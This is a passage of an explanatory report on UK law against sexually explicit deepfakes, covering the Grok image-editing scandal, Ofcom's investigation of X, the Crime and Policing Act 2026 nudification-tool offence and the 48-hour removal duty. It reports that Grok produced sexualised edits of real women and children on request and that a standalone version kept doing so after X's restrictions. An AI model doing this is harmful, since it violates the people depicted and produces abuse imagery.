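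The answer changes if her body shows through wet or transparent fabric, or if she is doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual. It is uncertain for other edits, such as one that puts a woman in a bikini at her office desk, where nobody would ordinarily see one. The Act does not make clear whether the test concerns the clothing or the whole scene. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, included images of "women in bikinis" in a list of things that "are abuse", according to Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Kendall*, but her description does not change the legal definition.

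### The wait and the Grok scandal

In July 2025, a few weeks after Royal Assent, the Ministry of Justice told a peer who asked for a date that the offences would start "in due course". Ministers brought other parts of the Act into force over the following months. The rules on digital identity, for example, began on 1 December, according to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 plans for commencement*.

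That month X launched a feature that let Grok edit images. Users began replying to photographs of women with "@grok put her in a bikini". By 8 January 2026 Grok was receiving up to 6,000 such requests an hour, according to Guardian figures cited in Queen Mary Legal Advice Centre's *Deepfakes and Consent*. Some users had it edit pictures to add blood and bruises to women's bodies, or to show teenage girls and children in revealing swimwear.

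The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million photorealistic sexualised images. MPs cited the figure in a letter to Kendall, published in TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026). "Sexualised" is broader than "intimate", so this is not a count of images that would have broken section 66E. Some of the material was clearly criminal under older law. Kendall reported in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026) that the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse material, had found "criminal imagery" of children as young as 11.

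X first restricted the tool to paying users. In the *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool*, Kendall called it "an insult" that Grok would still do this for anyone willing to pay. By 15 January X had announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, in places where that is illegal. That condition makes it unclear whether the promise covers ordinary bikinis in England and Wales. The Guardian found that users could still make and post such videos, and that a standalone version of Grok still undressed women on request. Musk, who owns X, said that critics "just wanted to suppress free speech".

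### The start date and the criticism

On 12 January Kendall told the Commons that the creation offence would come into force "this week" and would become a priority offence, which platforms must act against proactively (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2026). But the regulations, which Davies-Jones signed on 15 January, set the start date as 6 February.

The campaign's allies were relieved but irritated by the delay. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026) said the government would "finally" bring in the offence, a year after announcing it. It credited a joint campaign with Jodie, #NotYourPorn, McGlynn and Glamour, and did not mention #MyImageMyChoice. According to Westminster Brief's *Social Media*, a peer pointed out in the Lords on 14 January that ministers had been able for months to bring the offence into force, and asked why they had "waited until women and children were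 victimised on an industrial scale".

Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, gave the government's answer on 19 January. She said new offences often take effect only once regulations are made, which allows time for "operational preparedness" and for managing the effects on the criminal justice system. She added that a gap of 21 days after signing is standard.

This explains some delay, but not one of more than seven months. Levitt did not say what preparation had been unfinished in the autumn, or what had changed by January. Davies-Jones's letter to the Commons justice committee is more revealing, because it refers to "intense public concern in recent weeks". *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, says that the Grok controversy prompted the government to act. But Mills & Reeve report that ministers had already planned to bring the offence into force that winter, so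 the controversy may have brought the date forward by only a few weeks.

Without the delay, people who used Grok in December to make fake nudes of real women would probably have been committing the offence. Because it does not apply to images made before 6 February, the police could use the sharing offence against those who posted the images, but had no equivalent charge against those who made them and did not post them.

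### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X on the day of Kendall's statement. The case did not depend on the creation offence, because intimate image abuse was already a priority offence. Since March 2025, platforms had been required to take proportionate steps to keep such material from users and to remove it swiftly once they knew of it. Ofcom investigated whether X had met those duties, properly assessed the risks, and protected children from pornography.

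If X has broken the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block the site in the UK. Ofcom said in February that the Act's scope limited its investigation and that it was not investigating xAI, the company that owns Grok, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law*. The investigation therefore did not cover the standalone version of Grok.

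Kendall had told MPs that the investigation "must not take months and months" (Westminster Brief). It was still open when Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gave an update on 14 October. Ofcom had discovered that, in certain circumstances, accounts without a completed age check could see pornography on X. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside the questions about children's safety duties, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. After nine months, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which must come before any finding against X. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

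## Tools, platforms and policing after February 2026

On 6 February 2026, the day the creation offence took effect, the campaigners who had fought for it delivered a petition with 73,000 signatures to Downing Street. They wanted ways to get images removed without a prosecution, and stricter rules for the companies whose products make and spread them.

### The petition

In *Image-Based Abuse Petition Delivered to 10 Downing Street*, McGlynn (2026) writes that she delivered the petition with Jodie and representatives of Glamour, the End Violence Against Women Coalition and #NotYourPorn. She does not list #MyImageMyChoice among them, and it was not one of the three organisations that complained formally about the police in October. The last clear credit for its work on British law is Owen's thanks to Compton in February 2025. It may have helped informally since then, but its allies now lead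 the campaign in public.

Their main demand was faster removal of images. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026) called for orders requiring platforms, websites and perpetrators to remove images within 48 hours. It also wanted the police to have a similar power, modelled on their power over knife advertising, and internet companies to block foreign sites that refused to comply. The coalition said many women do not want a criminal case but "desperately want the images gone", so it also asked for civil remedies, pointing to Canada and the United States.

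The campaigners also wanted an Online Safety Commission. Ofcom regulates platforms' systems and does not handle individual complaints, so a woman who finds a deepfake of herself has to rely on overstretched charities. The commission would help her get it removed, gather evidence and pass on signs of wider problems to regulators.

The demand for a wider definition of an intimate image is harder to turn into criminal law. The current definition depends mostly on which parts of the body an image shows. The coalition argued that a picture of a Muslim woman without her hijab can be just as violating, and dangerous to her, and it acknowledged that the new offence might not cover Grok's basic bikini pictures. A definition based on context could cover both, but people would find it harder to know in advance what is illegal, and a court might have to decide whether the maker knew what the picture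 would mean to the woman in it.

The coalition also said that Grok had victimised around three million women and children, wrongly counting each image in the earlier estimate as a different person.

### What the Crime and Policing Act added

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April, less than three months after the petition. Ministers have brought it into force in stages.

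| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Offence of making or supplying a nudification tool | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Duty on platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Provisions for a registry of intimate images | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Offences of taking intimate images, copying temporary ones and sharing semen-defaced ones | In force only for limited purposes in August 2026 |
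| Image deletion orders | No start date in August 2026 |
| Online safety duties for AI chatbots not already regulated | The Act gives ministers a power to make regulations |

The offences of taking and copying complete much of what Owen proposed in 2024. The copying offence covers someone who takes a screenshot of an intimate picture that the sender meant to disappear, for example on Snapchat, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). Another new offence covers installing or adapting equipment, such as a hidden camera, to take intimate images without consent.

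Some deepfakes are now illegal to possess as well. Possessing explicit, realistic pornography that shows strangulation or suffocation has been an offence in England and Wales since 6 November, according to official guidance on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The offence can cover deepfakes because the people shown only have to look real. Someone who neither made nor requested them can still legally possess most sexually explicit deepfakes of adults.

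### Making or supplying a nudification tool

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A person commits this offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a phone app, a website or a file that changes what an existing AI model produces.

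The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the developer was making or supplying the thing for that use. The prosecution does not have to prove what the developer privately intended. A website that invites visitors to upload a photograph and see the woman in it naked would clearly meet the test, even if its owner had added a disclaimer.

General-purpose image software is a harder case. Many models can produce a nude if nothing prevents it, but few people would say that a company supplies a photo editor for that purpose just because some customers misuse it. They might if the company advertised the ability, or kept offering it after learning that thousands of people used it that way. The Act does not list the relevant circumstances, so the courts will have to decide how much weight to give advertising, safeguards and knowledge of misuse.

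The basic offence does not mention consent, so it covers even a tool built for adults who want fake nudes of themselves. The supplier's main protection is a defence, for which they must prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool to make such images without consent. A supplier who added one weak filter would probably fail if better ones were available at a reasonable cost. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block requests and watch for misuse, but a developer who publishes a model for download loses that control. The developer would presumably have to take reasonable steps before release, for instance by limiting the sexual material in the training data.

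Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, people investigating crime, Ofcom, and those assisting Ofcom's online safety work. Section 66I has no general defence of reasonable excuse like the one peers disputed in 2025. A company testing its own model for weaknesses would instead have to argue that it was not making the model for this use, or that it had taken all reasonable steps.

Internet companies are exempt when they only carry or temporarily store data for others. A host is also exempt if it did not know that a user had uploaded a nudification tool and removed it promptly on finding out. The wording is wide enough to cover code-sharing sites and perhaps app stores. Once a report from a victim or charity makes a host aware of a tool, the host loses this exemption if it leaves the tool up.

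If a company commits the offence, any director, manager or similar officer who consented to it or connived in it is guilty too. Carelessness is not enough, so a director who never asked what the product did would be harder to convict than one who approved it.

The maximum sentence is three years in prison, compared with six months for a user who creates an image. An offender goes on the sex offenders' register only if the sentence is at least 12 months. The offence does not cover merely possessing a tool. A parallel offence for tools that make child sexual abuse images covers possession and has a maximum sentence of five years, but that offence had no start date as of August 2026.

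British nationals and companies can commit this offence under the law of England and Wales while abroad, so a British developer cannot escape it just by moving the business overseas. The offence is much less useful against a foreign developer with no staff or property in Britain, even if a court accepted that supplying customers in England was a crime committed there. The coalition had asked for a ban "based on regulation, not just criminalisation", partly because it saw loopholes in relying on a criminal offence. A regulator can seek to have a website blocked without first finding and convicting its owner.

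The police had no dedicated government guidance for the first three and a half months, until the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) on 15 October. The ten-page document covers the offence, its defences and company liability. It is addressed to chief officers, including those of the transport, defence and nuclear police. It is non-statutory, so it does not have the force of law.

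### Removal, deletion and chatbots

Section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a deadline to platforms' existing duty to remove illegal intimate images swiftly. When the person in an image, or someone acting for them, makes a valid report, the platform must design its systems to take the image down as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours. The same applies to any copies the platform identifies. Search engines must stop showing the reported image in their results within the same period.

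The person reporting must give contact details and declare that the report is true and made in good faith. The platform can refuse if it thinks the image does not meet the legal definition or the report comes from the wrong person, but it must then offer a fast complaints procedure. The duty concerns the platform's systems and does not give victims the court order that the campaigners wanted. But if Ofcom finds a breach and orders a company to fix its handling of intimate images, the company commits a crime if it ignores the order without a reasonable excuse.

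The deadline covers only images whose sharing is an offence under section 66B. It would not apply to an ordinary bikini fake, or to invitations like the ones Jodie's friend posted. Priority-offence status matters more for such invitations, because it would require platforms to act without waiting for a report. In January, Kendall promised that status for the creation offence, but the government's summary of the Act does not include that change.

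The registry is meant to stop images from reappearing elsewhere. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers must designate an organisation, such as the Revenge Porn Helpline, to give internet companies information about known images. Companies can recognise copies using hashes, which are digital fingerprints calculated from a file. After an evaluation, ministers will be able to require companies to share hashes with the registry.

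Image deletion orders would deal with several of Owen's complaints about the older power to confiscate devices. A court could order an offender to destroy an image, delete it irrecoverably or remove it from the internet. The order could cover data stored on the offender's behalf, which should include cloud storage, and other intimate images of the same victim. A court could decline to make an order but would have to explain why. Disobeying an order could lead to five years in prison, ten times the maximum for making the image. Courts could make these orders only after a conviction, and not for offences committed before the power starts.

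The Act lets the technology secretary make regulations that would bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The regulations could require companies to reduce the risk of illegal AI-generated content and of people using chatbots to commit priority offences. Press reports made the Act sound more immediate. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* reported at Royal Assent that chatbots such as Grok "are required to protect users" from illegal content. In December the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) listed "closing loopholes on unregulated chatbots" among the government's actions so far, but the power to make regulations does not by itself place any duty on chatbot companies.

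In July 2026 the MP Jess Asato sued xAI under existing civil law over sexualised images that users had made with Grok after she criticised the chatbot and Elon Musk. One video appeared to show someone drugging her with chloroform for a sexual assault. She alleges misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, and wants the court to make xAI introduce permanent technical safeguards, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. Her lawyers say it is the first use of privacy law directly against an AI developer. If she wins, other victims will have a precedent, but they will still need money for lawyers.

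### The complaint about the police

On 7 October 2026, #NotYourPorn, the law firm Leigh Day and the legal charity Centre for Women's Justice submitted a police super-complaint, a procedure that lets designated organisations ask the police watchdogs to examine a widespread problem. The charity announced it in *Super-complaint launches over systemic failings to police image-based abuse* (2026). The three organisations argue that the police are failing victims of image-based abuse at every stage, citing testimony from more than 100 survivors, police data, academic research and evidence from support organisations.

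According to #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint*, only 4.5% of image-based abuse offences across 39 police forces in England and Wales led to a charge in 2025. The rate was below 1% in some forces, and several reported only one charge under section 66B all year. Home Office data showed 569 charges for image-based abuse in 2025/26.

The complaint compares those charges with almost 25,000 reports to the Revenge Porn Helpline in 2025. The number of reports indicates demand for help, but it can't be used to calculate a charging rate, because people can contact the helpline without going to the police and a report to it is not a recorded crime. Dividing the 569 charges by 25,000 gives about 2%, roughly half the rate the complaint found in the forces' own data.

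None of these figures measures how well the creation offence is working. The 4.5% rate is for 2025, before the offence existed. If the figure of 569 covers the usual April-to-March statistical year, it includes less than eight weeks in which the police could have used the offence. The published totals also do not separate deepfakes from real images.

The charging figures suggest that reforming the sharing offence was not enough to make charges common. Some forces' charging rates have fallen since the Online Safety Act offences began. This could mean that police are charging fewer people, or that more victims are coming forward while the number of charges stays the same.

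The survivors' accounts help explain why so few cases reach court. In a short survey, 44% of respondents had not reported the abuse to the police. Among those who had, 65% described problems with how officers gathered evidence, only 15% said the police had tried to get the images removed, and 48% would not report such abuse again. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages may not hold for all victims.

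Almost 80% of the complaint's 23 detailed case studies describe problems with evidence, such as officers failing to interview a suspect or examine a device. Many survivors said the police had told them to collect the evidence themselves, and some had to ask friends or relatives to download the images and take screenshots. Case studies cannot show how often this happens nationally, but training and clear instructions could reduce these specific failings. The complainants want national guidance, faster investigations, better handling of digital evidence, and more use of bail conditions and protective orders.

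No police reply to the complaint was known by early December. The National Police Chiefs' Council had separately acknowledged that intimate image abuse is "vastly under-reported" in its statement *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*. The council said it was working with the Home Office, academics and industry on ways to detect deepfakes.

### Looking for the first prosecutions

By early December there was also no publicly known prosecution for creating a deepfake under section 66E, requesting one under section 66F or supplying a tool under section 66I. Some may have gone unreported, because magistrates' courts hear many cases that no journalist attends. The offences are new, and investigations that involve searching devices can take months.

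In September, IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice as X Fails To Hand Over* (2026) reported that police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several Grok cases, including one involving Jess Davies, a broadcaster and campaigner. Victims said that X had not answered requests for information about the accounts. Some suspects were anonymous and others were overseas.

Changing the definition of the crime does not solve that problem. People can at least see when an anonymous account has posted an image. When someone makes a deepfake without sharing it, the victim may have nothing to report until a partner finds it or the police search the device for another reason. Prosecutions for creation alone may therefore come mostly from investigations into other crimes.

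### Scotland, Northern Ireland and the next review

Scotland and Northern Ireland are preparing similar laws. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), an August 2026 briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, reported that the Scottish Government had recently consulted on offences of creating or requesting an intimate image, following an approach like that of England and Wales. Northern Ireland's Department of Justice had consulted on a wider set of offences, covering creating, requesting, sharing and threatening to share sexually explicit deepfakes of adults. Northern Ireland's justice minister planned to add these offences to a sentencing bill already before the Assembly.

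Both could choose heavier penalties. The six-month maximum for creation in England and Wales is lower than any in Bailie's summary of foreign laws on making these images. The maximum is seven years in South Korea, five in Florida, and three in the Australian states of Victoria and New South Wales. South Korea also punishes possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfakes with up to three years in prison.

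Ministers are considering abuse that does not involve an intimate image. On 2 December the Ministry of Justice opened an eight-week call for evidence on real, altered or wholly synthetic images of women and girls that people use to degrade, threaten or otherwise harm them. One example is an ordinary social media photograph reposted with sexualised comments, much as Jodie's friend did. Others include AI-altered pictures with derogatory captions and footage from smart glasses.

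The End Violence Against Women Coalition welcomed the review but asked ministers to look beyond criminal law to civil remedies and the regulation of technology companies. The government has not yet proposed any new offence. If it does, it will have to distinguish abuse from rudeness when the image itself is harmless. Its working definition depends on how people use an image, which could reopen the argument about motive that campaigners won over the creation offence.
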